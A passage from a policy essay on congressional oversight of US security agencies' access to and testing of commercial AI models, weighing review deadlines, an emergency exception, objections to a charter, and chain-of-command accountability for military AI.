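| The request to wait | Also the committees within two days, and the public in the yearly report | A named official, in writing, for 14 days | Alder, before a judge |

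The second process takes longer for Alder only if the official can justify the delay. It requires more work from the government, and many more people have to keep the model secret. It also would not cover a company that chose not to take part or that published its weights without warning. To cover those companies, Congress would have to make review compulsory, as Gottheimer and Lawler propose.

### The case against these rules

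Security officials and companies can both object that the rules would slow urgent work. A defender who gets a model two weeks late may spend those weeks exposed. Fixed deadlines would avoid some of the delay by speeding up decisions that now have no deadline. Gillibrand's 48-hour exception shows how officials can do urgent military work first and explain it afterwards. But an exception that officials use every week becomes the normal procedure, so the yearly report should include how often they used it.

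People who want the security agencies out of commercial AI object instead that a charter would make the role respectable and harder to end. The telephone-records programme continued for years partly because officials could point to a court's approval. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, takes a less absolute position. One of its analysts told a House subcommittee in June that governments must not adopt powerful AI without strong safeguards for constitutional rights.

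Congress could answer much of this complaint by passing the limits without the charter. It can forbid the use of submitted models for attack, protect whistleblowers or restrict domestic surveillance without authorising NSA testing. If the role then faded after 2029, the prohibitions would do no harm. The appeal and the technical staff are harder to separate from a charter, because they need a lasting process to supervise. Someone who thinks the agencies will leave anyway should prefer the prohibitions alone.

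Defenders of NSPM-11 reply that military AI already has oversight, because commanders are accountable for how their units use it. Horowitz describes a chain of accountability that runs from the American people through the president to the person fighting, and notes that experts in both parties have long supported the principle. This system has advantages, because a commander can act at once and a court martial can punish crimes. Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would build on it by making one named commander accountable for each use of an AI weapon and requiring records so that others could check the decision later.

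The chain of command works best as oversight when a strike goes wrong. It offers little to a company disputing a label or an American whose records a model has searched, since neither is in the chain. The president heads the chain, so it can't restrain a president who gives an illegal order. It also isn't fair to hold a commander responsible for a hidden fault that the testers missed unless the testers are held responsible too.

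Horowitz reports growing concern that parts of the administration might not feel bound by the rules Congress sets, which would be a problem for the statutes as well. If that concern is right, enforcing a new prohibition would depend on people outside the executive branch, such as judges, who can order a practice to stop, and members of Congress, who can refuse to fund it. An expiry date would help because Congress can let a law lapse without the president's signature, but needs either his signature or a two-thirds vote to repeal one.
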